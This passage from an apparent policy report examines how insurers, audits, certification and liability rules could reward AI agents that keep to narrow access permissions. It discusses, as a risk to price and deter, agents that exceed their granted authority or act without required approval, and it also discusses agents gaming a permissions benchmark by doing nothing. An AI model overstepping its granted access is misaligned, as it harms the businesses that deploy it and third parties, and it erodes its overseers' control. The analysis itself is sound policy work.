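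Older policies that don't mention AI have a similar effect. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in such policies, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) described in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report's abstract, GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, calls this exposure largely unpriced, meaning a company's premium doesn't reflect what its agents can reach. AIUC sells insurance for agents, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

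Some insurers now sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Those ranges don't show whether an agent's permissions affect the price.

In November, the insurer Cowbell announced the policy most relevant to agent permissions, which is for smaller US businesses (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)). It is due to go on sale on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* explains that it addresses losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. Settling such a claim requires establishing what authority the agent had, so customers would have good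 reason to keep clear records of the permissions they grant.

Insurance against overreach could also make customers less careful, because the insurer would pay for part of the damage. The usual remedy is to make cover depend on precautions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, recommends this approach and cites cyber insurers, which already ask applicants detailed questions about their safeguards. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an underwriting framework that treats autonomy and delegated authority as matters of degree, which would suit premiums that vary with access.

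Insurers do not seem to reward narrow access yet. One interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive factor in underwriting. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour make agents hard to price. Few customers would notice a discount anyway. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, said in November that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

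### What could make narrow access visible

Several measures could help buyers tell a tight agent from a loose one, and most are at an early stage.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Common tests | Researchers have published benchmarks such as AmPermBench, but Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on tests they wrote or commissioned |
| Independent audits | Three of the Index's 30 agents had documented third-party testing at the end of 2025 |
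| Certification | AIUC certifies agents and also insures them |
| Government guidance | The US standards institute's 2026 concept paper on agent identity was a draft, and the GSA's revised clause was a proposal in June |
| Published revocation times | Anthropic's and OpenAI's launch posts for their reviewers gave none |

A shared test would give every agent the same tasks and compare the access it requested with the access each task needed. It would also have to report how many tasks each agent completed, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by requesting no access and doing nothing. If a task can be done with any of several minimal sets of permissions, the test should accept any of them. The testers should also keep some tasks secret so developers cannot tune their products to the test.

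An independent audit could examine things a customer can't, such as how a reviewer model handles real sessions. But an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so customers or insurers would do better to pay for the audit themselves. Audits also go out of date. Within six months of launching auto mode, Anthropic had changed the reviewer model and much of the information it receives.

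A certificate would be easier to use, because a buyer could ask for it without understanding the tests behind it. GovAI cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, a US organisation that tests the safety of electrical goods. AIUC combines certification with insurance, which helps because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But customers configure agents after buying them and can still run a certified agent with an administrator's credentials, so a certificate would have to specify the settings it covers.

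Buyers can use guidance to decide what to ask developers, but someone still has to check the answers. Claims about revocation times are the easiest to check, because any customer could revoke a permission and time how long the agent keeps its access, without an auditor or a common benchmark.

Liability can reward a tight agent even if buyers never learn which one is tight. In the example with hidden quality, suppose that every developer had to pay for damage its agents caused by exceeding their grants, and that this averaged 2 per sale for the tight agent and 14 for the loose one. Even if both still sold at 90, the tight agent would now earn 73 and the loose one 71.

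Much of that cost may currently fall on the company that deploys the agent. The British law firm Stewarts warns in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a company's cyber insurance will not automatically cover attacks its agent makes on others. Insurance for professional errors may apply, but generally only if someone alleges that the company itself did something wrong. A company that understood this would have a strong reason to want narrow access, but it would still have to identify an agent that provides it.

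Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the provider's fees. That result depends on both sides understanding the risk. When only the developer knows how loosely its agent is restricted, making it pay for the damage gives it a reason to use that knowledge. In Tsoy's model, adding new liability encourages investment when safety work can prevent most of the cost, but otherwise it can reduce profits so much that companies invest less. Developers are therefore better placed to bear liability for an agent that exceeds its permissions than for damage done within permissions the customer made too broad.
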